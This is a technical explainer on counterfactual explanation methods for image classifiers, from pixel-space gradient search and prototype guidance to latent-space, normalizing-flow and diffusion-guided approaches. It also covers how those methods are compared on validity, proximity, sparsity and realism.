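# Counterfactual explanation methods for image classifiers and how they are evaluated against one another

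## What a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes: pneumonia or healthy lung, blond or not blond, one of a thousand kinds of object. Training sets the network's millions of internal numbers, but nobody can tell from those numbers why the network made a particular decision. A counterfactual explanation is an edited copy of the image that the classifier assigns to a different class. A user compares the two images to find out what the decision depended on. The original is called the factual image, the edited copy is the counterfactual, and the class that the edit aims for is the target class. The classifier whose decision needs explaining is the classifier under study.

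The familiar alternative to a counterfactual is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each region of the factual image by how much it contributed to the decision. A heat map shows where the evidence is, while a counterfactual shows what evidence would have to change, and into what, for the classifier to choose the other class. *FiRe* (2026) makes a similar distinction.

Pneumonia appears on a chest X-ray as cloudy areas in the lung, and a healthy lung is clear in the same places, so heat maps for a sick and a healthy patient can highlight the same spots. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, asked 118 people, nearly all without medical experience, to predict what a pneumonia classifier would decide on 12 X-rays. One group had counterfactuals, and two others had heat maps from the standard methods LIME and LRP. The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's decisions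 better than either heat map group, by about one and a half standard deviations. That is a big effect, but the task suits counterfactuals. Mertes and colleagues expect the advantage to be greatest where the classifier uses the same regions to decide between pneumonia and healthy.

Heat maps also explain little when a classifier has found nothing. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that methods that mask parts of an image can locate a tumour, but have nothing to locate in a scan classified as tumour-free. A counterfactual can still show what would have to appear in that scan for the classifier to report a tumour.

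### From loan decisions to images

Counterfactual explanations came into machine learning through decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank refusing someone a loan. The explanation is that the applicant earns £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. The applicant can act on this, or contest it, without knowing anything about the model's internals. In general, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those values had been different and all others the same. Wachter and colleagues took the notion of the "closest possible world" from philosophy. They use it to define the best explanation as the smallest change that alters the outcome.

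A counterfactual explanation describes the model's behavior rather than causes in the world. If a classifier labels people blond partly because the background is bright, a correct counterfactual may darken the background and leave the hair unchanged. The result will be a poor picture of a dark-haired person, but it will reveal a real flaw in the classifier.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of counterfactual explanation to image classifiers. It takes a second image that the classifier already assigns to the target class and searches for regions that, when pasted into the factual image, would change the classifier's decision to that class. Most later methods synthesise the change instead of copying it from another image. Both approaches are difficult because a single pixel value, unlike an applicant's income, means nothing to people.

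### The optimisation problem

Write x for the factual image, x′ for the counterfactual, f for the classifier under study, y′ for the target class and d for some distance between images. M stands for the data manifold, the small part of the space of all pixel arrays that real images occupy. The search is then:

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ M

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) states the problem this way for a two-class decision, and *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) uses nearly the same formula. The original formulation, by Wachter and colleagues in 2017, was looser and did not include M. They minimised λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f returns a number and y′ is the desired one, and raised the weight λ until the prediction was close enough to y′.

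Non-image examples show most clearly what M rules out. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses a toy loan classifier with two inputs, salary and number of pets. The classifier will return a decision for an applicant with minus two pets, but no such applicant exists, so the point lies off the manifold. Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice when explaining a network that predicts law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Their first search proposed race codes such as 0.3 and −0.4, but the data contain only 0 and 1.

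Validity is the condition f(x′) = y′, and the flip rate is the share of attempts over many images that meet it. Validity depends on the output of the classifier under study, not on what the picture seems to show. When Mertes and colleagues used a network that translated X-rays between "healthy" and "pneumonia" without any reference to their classifier, only 37.75% of the translated images changed the classifier's decision. The figure rose to 94.68% when they added the classifier's decision to the training objective.

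Proximity means that d(x, x′) is small, which is informative only if the distance d is specified. Realism, which many papers call plausibility, is the condition x′ ∈ M. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes it both as a person's judgement that the change is plausible and as the technical requirement that x′ is not an outlier among real images. An image can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. A more realistic image is also not always a better explanation. Bender and colleagues argue that a crude image that correctly shows which features the classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that does not.

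### Two factors and three answers

Sparsity and diversity are easier to explain with numbers. Suppose a classifier for blond hair depends on only two semantic factors (properties of the image that a person can name): the lightness of the hair, a, and the brightness of the background, b, both on scales where 0 is the average image. The classifier computes the score 2a + b and labels the image "blond" when the score is above 3. The factual image is at (2, 1) and scores 5, so a counterfactual must lower the score by at least 2.

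The shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it, in the direction of the weights (2, 1). It ends at (1.2, 0.6) and has length 2/√5, or about 0.89. Two other routes each change one factor and hold the other fixed.

| Counterfactual | Change in a | Change in b | Straight-line distance | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.6) | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
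| (2, −1) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

All three points lie on the boundary, and moving slightly past it changes the answer to "not blond". But a user learns different things from them. At (1.2, 0.6) both the hair and the background are somewhat darker, so a user can't tell from that picture alone which of the two mattered, or whether both did. The point (1, 1) shows that darker hair is enough. The point (2, −1), the furthest away of the three, shows that a darker background is enough with the hair untouched, which is what a developer would most want to know.

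Sparsity is the degree to which an edit changes few semantic factors, so (1, 1) and (2, −1) are sparse and the nearest point is not. Whether the nearest point is also sparse depends on the choice of d. Euclidean (straight-line) distance favours small changes to every coordinate. Under the L1 distance, which is the sum of absolute changes, (1, 1) is the nearest point. Wachter and colleagues recommended a weighted L1 distance because it tends to leave most variables unchanged. L1 distance favours sparse edits here because the coordinates are hair and background. Applied to pixels, it favours edits that change few pixels, but not necessarily few factors. Darkening the background, for example, changes a large share of the image but only one factor. Bender and colleagues therefore prefer edits that are sparse in a semantically meaningful space to edits that are merely small. Their example is a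 face already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", where one decisive change to the mouth explains more than a smaller, faint mixture of changes to unrelated pixels.

An explainer may return several counterfactuals for one factual image, and the set is diverse if its members change different factors, as (1, 1) and (2, −1) do. Wachter and colleagues pointed out, in connection with race, that a counterfactual that changes an attribute is evidence that the decision depends on it, but one that leaves the attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute is irrelevant. Diversity is therefore useful, because someone who sees only (1, 1) would conclude that the classifier responds to hair and miss that it also responds to the background.

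Real classifiers for blond hair behave rather like the invented one. In commonly used face photographs, the label "blond" correlates with the labels for women and heavy makeup. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an edit straight across the decision boundary can change hair colour, makeup and apparent gender together, while an edit along one factor at a time separates them. There is no known correct counterfactual to compare with in either case, and the three points in the table show why the nearest counterfactual is not an obvious substitute.

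### Why an adversarial change explains nothing

Without the condition x′ ∈ M, the search fails in a more basic way. Suppose the example has a third quantity c, the strength of a faint pixel pattern that no real photograph contains and no person could notice. In every training image c is 0, so training never corrects whatever weight the classifier happens to put on it. If the score is 2a + b + 10c, lowering c to −0.2 brings the score from 5 to 3 at a distance of 0.2, compared with 0.89 for the best change in hair and background. A search for the smallest change will therefore alter c almost exclusively, and the user will see two pictures that look identical but are classified differently.

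An adversarial change is a change, usually imperceptible, that flips a classifier's decision without altering what the image shows. Image classifiers are prone to such changes because images have so many pixels. Oueslati and colleagues cite the fast gradient sign method, which attacks a classifier by shifting every pixel value by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the classifier's gradient. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, each shift would move it slightly in the same direction. A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million values. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and weights averaging only 0.001 in size, an invisible shift of 1/255, or one brightness level, would move the score by about 12.

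An adversarial attack makes a valid change to the image. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) warn in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* that this change may be nearer to the factual image than a proper counterfactual is, so a small distance cannot by itself count in a method's favour. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, note that standard gradient methods on pixels tend to produce adversarial examples, and search along a low-dimensional manifold instead.

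Wachter and colleagues recognised the difficulty from the start and called an adversarial change a counterfactual "by a different name". They blamed distance functions that favour many small changes, and the fact that the resulting images seem to lie just outside the space of real ones. They concluded that coming from a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) traces the problem to directions in which the classifier's gradients explode, and penalises these directions because they lead the search off the manifold. The two fields could also be said to have different goals. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) observes that an imperceptible change is the goal of an attack but a failure for an explanation.

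The condition x′ ∈ M rules out the faint pattern c but not every accident of training. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), treat the two searches as formally equivalent and attribute their difference in explanatory value to meaning. They argue that a change explains if it affects features that people understand, and that neither a distance nor an appeal to possible worlds settles whether it does. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, agree about possible worlds, because the manifold also contains adversarial examples, in the form of realistic images that the classifier gets wrong. They disagree about distance and construct one from the features of networks trained to resist attacks, so that changes in adversarial directions count as large. Bender and colleagues (2025) also hold that staying on the manifold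 does not protect a search from local quirks of the classifier.

### Generative models and standard datasets

Nobody can specify M exactly, so most methods approximate it with a generative model, a network that learns from examples to produce similar images. Zaher and colleagues describe the usual approach, in which a generator maps short vectors to images and the set of all its possible outputs serves as the data manifold. This set differs from M wherever the model has failed to learn the data accurately.

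An encoder is a network that turns an image into a shorter vector, and the space of these vectors is called the latent space. An autoencoder joins an encoder to a decoder and learns to rebuild each image from its vector. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also arranges the latent space so that random vectors decode to plausible images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which makes images from random vectors, against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps each image to a unique latent vector of the same size, from which it can recover the image exactly. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. According to Oueslati and colleagues, early counterfactual methods used GANs, which are often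 unstable to train, and VAEs, which tend to produce blurry images, before diffusion models became the standard.

Experiments often use the same few datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. ImageNet has more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs, and its contest uses 1,000 classes. CelebA, the face dataset from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), matters most for counterfactuals. According to the survey *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation* (2022), it has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each image with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, and CelebA-HQ is a selection of 30,000 of these images at 1024 × 1024 pixels. The attributes include smiling and blond hair, so researchers can train a classifier on one attribute and then check which of the others an edit has changed.

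## Search in pixel space and in the latent space of a generator

Neural networks are differentiable, so a program can compute how a classifier's output would respond to a small change in any pixel. The first counterfactual searches on images used these derivatives to change the pixels directly. Later searches extend the derivatives back through a generative model, so that they change a short latent vector from which the model generates the image.

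### Gradient descent on pixels

Training adjusts a classifier's weights while the images stay fixed. In a pixel search the weights stay fixed and the image changes, so as to minimise

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ d(x, x′)

The prediction loss ℓ is large when the classifier gives the target class a low probability. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The weight λ sets how much the distance penalty d counts, so raising it keeps the counterfactual closer to the original image. Wachter and colleagues attached λ to the prediction term instead, so raising it in their version puts more weight on reaching the target class. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still starts from their framework.

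The search repeats four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the current image x′, which begins as a copy of the factual image, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Stop if the probability of the target class has passed a threshold, or if the steps have run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

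A search can get stuck in a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as a diverse set of counterfactuals.

With a probability threshold of 0.5, the search stops on the decision boundary, and with 0.99 it continues well into the target class. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, call the two results tipping-point and convincing counterfactuals and recommend showing both. A tipping-point image between a cat and a dog may have ears that look like neither animal's, while a convincing one shows the complete change but may exaggerate it.

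Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, tried the plain search on MNIST. Their classifier was trained partly on adversarial examples, which usually improves counterfactuals. They set λ to 0.001, since higher values kept the search from reaching the target class, and stopped when the target class reached a probability of 0.99 or after 500 steps. When they tried to turn a 5 into a 1, the search produced a noisy image that resembled no digit. They made dozens of other attempts, and many of those also failed. They then ran a method by Schut and colleagues that changes fewer pixels and averages over an ensemble of classifiers. On the same 5, the probability of the target class was still about 0.00001 when the steps ran out.

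Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, attribute the noise to the classifier's lack of training off the data manifold, where the steepest route to the decision boundary very probably leads. They tested this with points on a helix in three-dimensional space, where they could calculate the distance to the manifold exactly. The classifier separated the upper half of the helix from the lower. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for descent in the original coordinates and 0.01 for descent in the latent space of a generative model.

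### Prototypes as a guide

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, kept the search in pixel space but added two terms that pull it towards real images. With δ for the change x′ − x, they minimise

c·L_pred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + L_AE + L_proto

L_pred falls as any other class's score rises relative to the original class's, until it leads by a fixed margin, so the user does not choose a target class. The two norms of δ favour changes that are few and small. The autoencoder term, L_AE = γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖₂², measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the image. An autoencoder trained on real images reconstructs similar images well and others poorly, so the term penalises images unlike the training data.

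L_AE does not measure which class the image resembles. In one of the paper's examples, the search without L_proto altered a few pixels of a 5, and the classifier labeled the result a 3. The image still looked nearly like a 5, and so did the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. A slightly altered 5 is a plausible digit, so L_AE penalizes it only a little.

The prototype term supplies the missing class information. The classifier first labels a sample of training images, and an encoder E turns them into latent vectors. For each class, the method averages the K vectors nearest to the factual image's latent vector to get the class's prototype. It then picks the nearest prototype outside the original class and adds L_proto = θ‖E(x′) − prototype‖₂² to the loss. With this term, the same 5 became a readable 6, but more pixels changed. The paper also introduced two realism scores, IM1 and IM2.

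Prototypes also save time. When only the classifier's outputs are available, estimating the gradient takes two predictions per pixel, or 1,568 for each step on an MNIST digit. Because the prototype already gives the search a direction, Van Looveren and Klaise can drop L_pred and query the classifier once per step, to check whether the class has changed. But the classifier then affects the result only through that check and through the labels it gives the images used to build the prototypes. The direction of the edit comes from what images of the other class look like on average. If dark-haired people in the data tend to stand in front of dark backgrounds, an edit toward dark hair may also darken the background, even if the background has no effect on the classifier's output.

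### Moving the search into a latent space

The prototype method uses its autoencoder only to score images that the pixel search proposes, whereas a latent search generates the images with the decoder. *Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) is a deliberately simple baseline for latent search. It encodes the factual image as a latent vector z, decodes z, and runs the classifier on the decoded image. The loss measures how far the target class's probability is from a desired value such as 0.5. The method moves z a small step against the gradient of this loss and repeats until the probability is close enough. The final decoded image is the counterfactual. The loss has no distance penalty, so the method relies on starting at the factual image and stopping early to keep the counterfactual close to it.

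The invented hair classifier from the previous section gives an image the score 2a + b + 10c, where a stands for hair, b for background and c for a faint pattern. If a decoder trained on real photographs turns a latent vector (a, b) into an image with c = 0, it cannot produce the pattern. The latent gradient is then (2, 1), so the search changes only hair and background and ends at (1.2, 0.6).

The decoder also sets how much each latent coordinate changes the image. Suppose the latent vector is (a, b/3), so that one unit of the second coordinate changes the background by three. The latent gradient becomes (2, 3), and the search lowers a by 0.31 and b by 1.38. The classifier is the same, but the resulting picture makes it appear to depend mainly on the background. In general, as Dombrowski and colleagues show, a small latent gradient step changes the image in proportion to JJᵀ∇f instead of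 ∇f, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latent coordinates. The factor JJᵀ removes directions in which the decoder cannot change the image and enlarges those in which it changes the image quickly.

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their baseline with four pixel searches on a classifier that separates fours from nines, with a target probability of 0.5:

| Method | Pixels changed | Seconds per image | Typicality of pixel values (higher is better) |
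|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel descent | 96.9% | 0.32 | 0.105 |
| Pixel descent, values clipped to the normal range | 60.0% | 0.39 | 0.112 |
| Pixel descent, weighted L1 distance | 46.5% | 0.41 | 0.131 |
| Prototype method | 15.5% | 7.3 | 0.129 |
| Latent-CF | 29.7% | 1.38 | 0.133 |

Wachter and colleagues proposed the weighted distance, which penalizes changes more heavily in pixels that vary little across the data. Latent-CF was a compromise, about five times faster than the prototype method and sparser than plain descent. Part of its sparsity comes from the black borders of MNIST images, which an autoencoder rarely changes. The typicality score is a weak measure of whether an image looks like a digit, because it is computed for each pixel separately.

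REVISE, by Joshi and colleagues, runs a similar search in the latent space of a VAE and penalizes the distance between the original image and the counterfactual. When Theobald and colleagues ran it on MNIST, the images were cleaner than those from pixel search, but some were still wrong. One image that the classifier labeled a 1 with a probability of at least 0.99 was an arbitrary symbol. Averaging over 50 classifiers barely helped. A decoder makes adversarial changes harder to reach, but it can still output images unlike any in the training data, and the search can find them.

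### Several edits at once

A single latent search tends to return the obvious edit, such as adding or removing a smile for a smile classifier. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call such counterfactuals trivial because they reveal nothing to a developer about the classifier's flaws. Their method, DiVE, searches for several latent changes ε₁, …, εₙ at once. Each change has its own prediction loss and a proximity penalty, ‖x − x′‖₁ + γ‖ε‖₁. The γ‖ε‖₁ term favours changing few latent coordinates. A diversity term sums the squared cosines of the angles between the changes, which pushes them towards right angles.

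Changing few latent coordinates means changing few semantic factors only if each coordinate represents one factor. DiVE therefore uses a β-TCVAE, a VAE trained to encourage this separation. Even then, several orthogonal edits could all change the smile in slightly different ways. DiVE estimates each coordinate's influence on the classifier from its average squared gradient, and these averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The most successful version of DiVE uses the full matrix to group coordinates that affect the classifier together, and lets each counterfactual change only one group. If the smile falls into one group, the other counterfactuals have to change the classifier's decision without altering the smile.

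A counterfactual counted as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction but not that of a separately trained face network. On a CelebA classifier for the attribute "young", 51% of DiVE's counterfactuals were non-trivial with the groups and 44% without them, compared with 19% for xGEM+, an earlier latent search that Rodríguez and colleagues rebuilt with a better autoencoder. Switching xGEM+ to a β-TCVAE raised its share to 35%, so about half of the total gain came from the latent space rather than the search. Adversarial changes would also count as non-trivial, so the figures depend on the decoder to keep them out.

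In another experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not, so a faithful edit towards "smiling" should often make a woman look like a man. From the classifier's own behaviour, they estimated that 75% of these counterfactuals should change the apparent gender. DiVE changed it in 22% and xGEM+ in 29%. In the other direction, the estimate was 67% and DiVE reached 36%. The figures for an unbiased classifier were 10% and 7%, so the counterfactuals revealed the bias but greatly understated it. DiVE is still used as a reference method. *XposedMIA* (2026), which studies how explanations can leak whether an image was in the training data, describes it alongside a method that edits regions of the image.

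### Learned transformations and invertible networks

DiVE and Latent-CF run a new optimisation for every image. Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, moved the optimisation into training so that users could go through many examples quickly. Their method, C3LT, learns a small network g that maps the latent vector of any image in one class to that of a counterfactual in another class. A second network, h, maps back. The training loss has four parts, which penalise a wrong class, a large distance from the factual image, a failure to return to the starting point after applying g and then h, and images that a discriminator classifies as generated. After training, producing a counterfactual only requires encoding the image, applying g a few times and decoding the result.

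C3LT works with pretrained generators. Khorram and Li used it with BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, to turn leopards into tigers and huskies into wolves at 256 × 256 pixels. BigGAN also generated the factual images, which avoided the problem of encoding real photographs. C3LT needs a separate training run for each pair of classes, and the 1,000 ImageNet classes form 499,500 pairs.

ECINN computes counterfactuals without a search or a learned transformation, but it works only if the classifier is itself an invertible network. Such a classifier maps each image to a latent vector z and chooses the class whose mean vector is nearest. For each class, Hvilshøj and colleagues average the latent vectors of the training images that the classifier assigns to it, expecting backgrounds and poses to cancel out. They subtract the original class's average from the target class's average to get a vector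 Δ, then run the network backwards from z + αΔ to produce the counterfactual.

Setting α to α₀, which has a closed formula, puts the image exactly on the decision boundary. A second value, α₁ = 4/5 + α₀/2, is a rule of thumb for a confident flip. For an image at its own class's mean, α₀ is 1/2 and α₁ is 1.05, just past the mean of the target class. The procedure takes one forward and one backward pass, while some competing methods query the classifier a thousand times. But Δ depends only on the two classes, so every image is shifted in the same latent direction. The result therefore shows more about how the classifier separates the classes in general than about what decided a particular case.

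Dombrowski and colleagues use an invertible network only as the generator, so the classifier can have any architecture. They train a normalizing flow on the images, then take gradient steps in its latent space to increase the target class's probability, again without a distance penalty. Because the flow is invertible, encoding an image loses no information. They also prove that, for a well-trained flow and a sufficiently thin data manifold, the part of each step that leads off the manifold shrinks towards zero. In their CelebA examples, edits from "not blond" to "blond" mostly changed the hair.

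Flows need a lot of memory because every layer must be as large as the image. For bigger images, Dombrowski and colleagues instead used an autoencoder or a GAN, which can be inverted only approximately. With StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces, they produced counterfactuals at 1024 × 1024 pixels, though they shrank the images to 64 × 64 before passing them to the classifier.

### What the generator costs

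Using an approximate inverse of the generator to encode an image introduces reconstruction error. When Goldwasser and Hooker encoded CelebA faces for StyleGAN3 and decoded them unchanged, some of the reconstructions had a different profile, eyes or hair. A user comparing the factual image with the counterfactual will mistake these differences for part of the explanation. In the worst case, the reconstruction already crosses the classifier's threshold, so the search stops before its first step and every visible difference is due to reconstruction error. Dombrowski and colleagues reduce the problem for GANs and VAEs by comparing the counterfactual with the decoded factual image when they compute difference maps.

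A generator also has to be trained on the kind of image it edits. Goldwasser and Hooker started from a StyleGAN3 already trained on other faces, and adapting it to CelebA still took three days on four graphics cards. The training images need not match the edited ones exactly. Rodríguez and colleagues trained DiVE's autoencoder on some letters of the alphabet and used it to explain a classifier of other letters. DiVE still found non-trivial counterfactuals and outperformed xGEM+. However, those were 32 × 32 black-and-white images, and a generator can reuse strokes across letters more easily than it can reuse the anatomy of faces for chest X-rays.

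Latent searches can leave the data manifold too. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, note that optimisation can carry z outside the region from which a VAE expects its latent vectors. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, trace the fault to measuring latent steps with ordinary straight-line distance, as if a step of a given length meant the same everywhere. They replace it with a Riemannian metric, a rule for length that varies from point to point:

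M(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

J_μ contains the derivatives of the decoder's average output, and J_σ contains those of its uncertainty. Pegios and colleagues construct the uncertainty to be small near the training data and to grow elsewhere. Each step follows M⁻¹∇ instead of the plain gradient ∇, which penalizes routes through regions far from the training data. The metric also corrects for the decoder's scale. In the hair example with latent vector (a, b/3), the first term of M alone restores the original direction, (2, 1).

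This is compatible with the proof by Dombrowski and colleagues, which concerns steps that leave a thin manifold sideways, not steps across gaps in it. Pegios and colleagues built a curved surface with a hole in it, and a flow trained on the surface barely represented the hole. Searches in the flow's latent space crossed the hole. On census data, ordinary latent descent flipped 99% of decisions within 50 steps, while the two Riemannian versions flipped 70% and 67%. By 150 steps the Riemannian versions had flipped 97% and stayed much closer to the training data, at a mean distance of 0.05 against 0.41 for ordinary descent. Pegios and colleagues did not test the method on images, where computing M requires the derivative of every pixel with respect to every latent coordinate. Zaher and colleagues apply a related idea to images with perceptual geodesics.

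The last problem is that a classifier trained on images tends to return probabilities near 0 or 1 almost everywhere and to switch abruptly at the boundary, which Theobald and colleagues call the plateau effect. If a two-class classifier turns a score s into a probability p with the logistic function, the derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 on the boundary but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so a search that maximizes the target class's probability directly starts with a gradient close to zero. Using cross-entropy as the objective largely cancels this factor while the target class is still unlikely.

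Using an ensemble of classifiers does not remove the abrupt changes in probability, and a VAE makes them worse. Regions full of training images take up most of a VAE's latent space, while the unrealistic images between classes occupy thin layers. Within such a layer, the probability can jump from near 0 to near 1 over a tiny latent distance, so the search stops while the picture is still halfway between two digits. The probability may also rise and fall several times. In one attempt to turn a 3 into an 8, REVISE with an ensemble was stuck in a local maximum for more than 200 steps and then returned an unrealistic image. Theobald and colleagues' method, CLARITY, trains an ensemble of classifiers directly on latent vectors, which gives smoother probabilities and better images. However, CLARITY cannot explain an existing classifier because it trains new ones.

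### Counterfactual Attacks and PLACE

The newest latent searches still update the latent code z by repeated gradient steps. Counterfactual Attacks (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) repeats the step z ← z + η∇f(G(z)), where G is the generator, f the classifier's output and η the step size, until f reaches a chosen value. Latent-CF and Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals had already used repeated gradient ascent, although Goldwasser and Hooker present theirs as the first counterfactual method to do so. Its practical advantage is that it works with a modern generator such as StyleGAN3 without modification and has no penalty weights to tune.

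The more original part is a list of scores that describes each edit. For every labelled attribute, such as lipstick or wavy hair, a simple model predicts the attribute from the latent vector, and the score is the change in that prediction from the factual image to the counterfactual. Averaged over 100 counterfactuals, the scores suggested that the classifiers for youth, attractiveness and gender all relied on makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows. The scores cover only labelled attributes. In one gender counterfactual the hair became visibly shorter, but no score measured this because CelebA has no label for hair length. A high score also does not prove that the classifier uses an attribute, since the generator may have changed it along with something else.

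The evidence that the edits are good consists mostly of examples. In one from MNIST, a 6 that the classifier had misclassified as a 0 was classified correctly after its upper stroke was lengthened. Goldwasser and Hooker did not compare their method with a wide range of others, explaining that they were aiming for ease of use rather than the best images.

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, take the opposite approach and add penalties. Their method, PLACE, searches the latent space of an ordinary autoencoder, and a normalizing flow estimates how probable each latent vector is among images of the target class. The loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

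- max(0.5 + ε − p, 0), where p is the probability of the target class. With ε = 0.05, the CelebA setting, the term vanishes once p reaches 0.55.
- the straight-line distance between the old and new latent vectors.
- the negative logarithm of the flow's density for the new vector, given the target class.
- LPIPS, a distance between images based on the features of a deep network.

In a comparison on smile classification in CelebA, PLACE, CLARITY and REVISE all changed the classifier's decision every time. In the table, FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. Higher is better for log density, and lower is better for the other metrics.

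| Method | LPIPS | FID | L2 distance | Log density | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARITY | 0.244 | 105.0 | 79.0 | −2210 | 10,424 |
| REVISE | 0.952 | 442.7 | 265.4 | −1909 | 4,269 |
| PLACE | 0.210 | 124.3 | 92.7 | −1951 | 7,526 |

PLACE has the best LPIPS, which is one of the terms it minimises, and CLARITY has the best FID and L2 distance. Lenkiewicz and colleagues emphasise log density, but PLACE optimises that as well. REVISE still scores higher on log density, even though it has by far the worst FID and LPIPS, so a latent vector can evidently be probable under the flow and still decode to a poor image. On MNIST, PLACE had the best log density, at −121 against −134 for CLARITY and −136 for REVISE, but its L2 distance was 16.0, against about 13.8 for the others.

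The density term also shares the prototype's weakness of drawing the edit towards typical images of the target class, including features that the classifier may ignore. None of these measurements would detect this problem. Lenkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion methods achieve strong results but require more computation, and they leave a comparison with them to future work.

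## Search guided by diffusion models

A latent search encodes the photograph as a vector and reconstructs it, which loses detail. A diffusion model can instead start from a partly noised copy of the photograph, which still has the pose, the background and the outline of the face. The model then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. However, the classifier under study was trained on clean images, so its gradient is unreliable on the noisy intermediate images. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain a usable gradient and how they keep the edit from spreading over the whole image.

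### Noising, denoising and guidance

Adding noise takes one formula. For any step t between 1 and T, the noisy version of the factual image x is

zₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise of the same size as the image and αₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. At αₜ = 0.5 the picture and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71. During training, a network receives zₜ and t and learns to predict ε.

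Generation runs the steps backwards. From zₜ the network computes a mean μ(zₜ) and a variance Σ(zₜ), and the program draws the slightly cleaner image zₜ₋₁ from the normal distribution with those values. Classifier guidance, in the form that Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol gave it in 2021, shifts the mean before the draw:

zₜ₋₁ ~ N( μ(zₜ) − Σ(zₜ)∇L(zₜ), Σ(zₜ) )

The loss L is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability. If a pixel has mean 0.50, variance 0.01 and gradient −3, its new value is drawn from a distribution centred on 0.53 instead of 0.50. Multiplying the gradient by a larger guidance strength increases the classifier's influence on the result.

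To make a counterfactual, the method adds noise to the factual image up to an intermediate step τ, then denoises it with guidance. A larger τ allows more change but preserves less of the original.

Dhariwal and Nichol guided their diffusion model with a classifier trained specially on noisy images. This doesn't help explain an existing classifier, because the result would explain the special one instead. An ordinary classifier hasn't been trained on noisy images, so its gradients on them are about as arbitrary as they are elsewhere off the data manifold. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie tested this on a small sample of CelebA faces in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). Guidance with gradients taken directly on the noisy images changed the classifier's decision for 19.7% of the faces, compared with 8.6% for noising and denoising without guidance. With gradients taken on denoised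 images, the figure was 97.9%.

### DiME: denoise fully at every step

DiME, the method from that paper, needs the factual image, a target class, access to the classifier's gradients, and a diffusion model trained without labels on the same kind of images. At each noisy step t it does the following:

1. Run the ordinary denoising chain from zₜ all the way down to a clean image xₜ.
2. Apply the classifier to xₜ and add up a classification loss, a perceptual distance from the factual image and a small pixel distance.
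3. Take the gradient of this sum with respect to xₜ, divide it by √αₜ, and use it in the guidance formula to draw zₜ₋₁.

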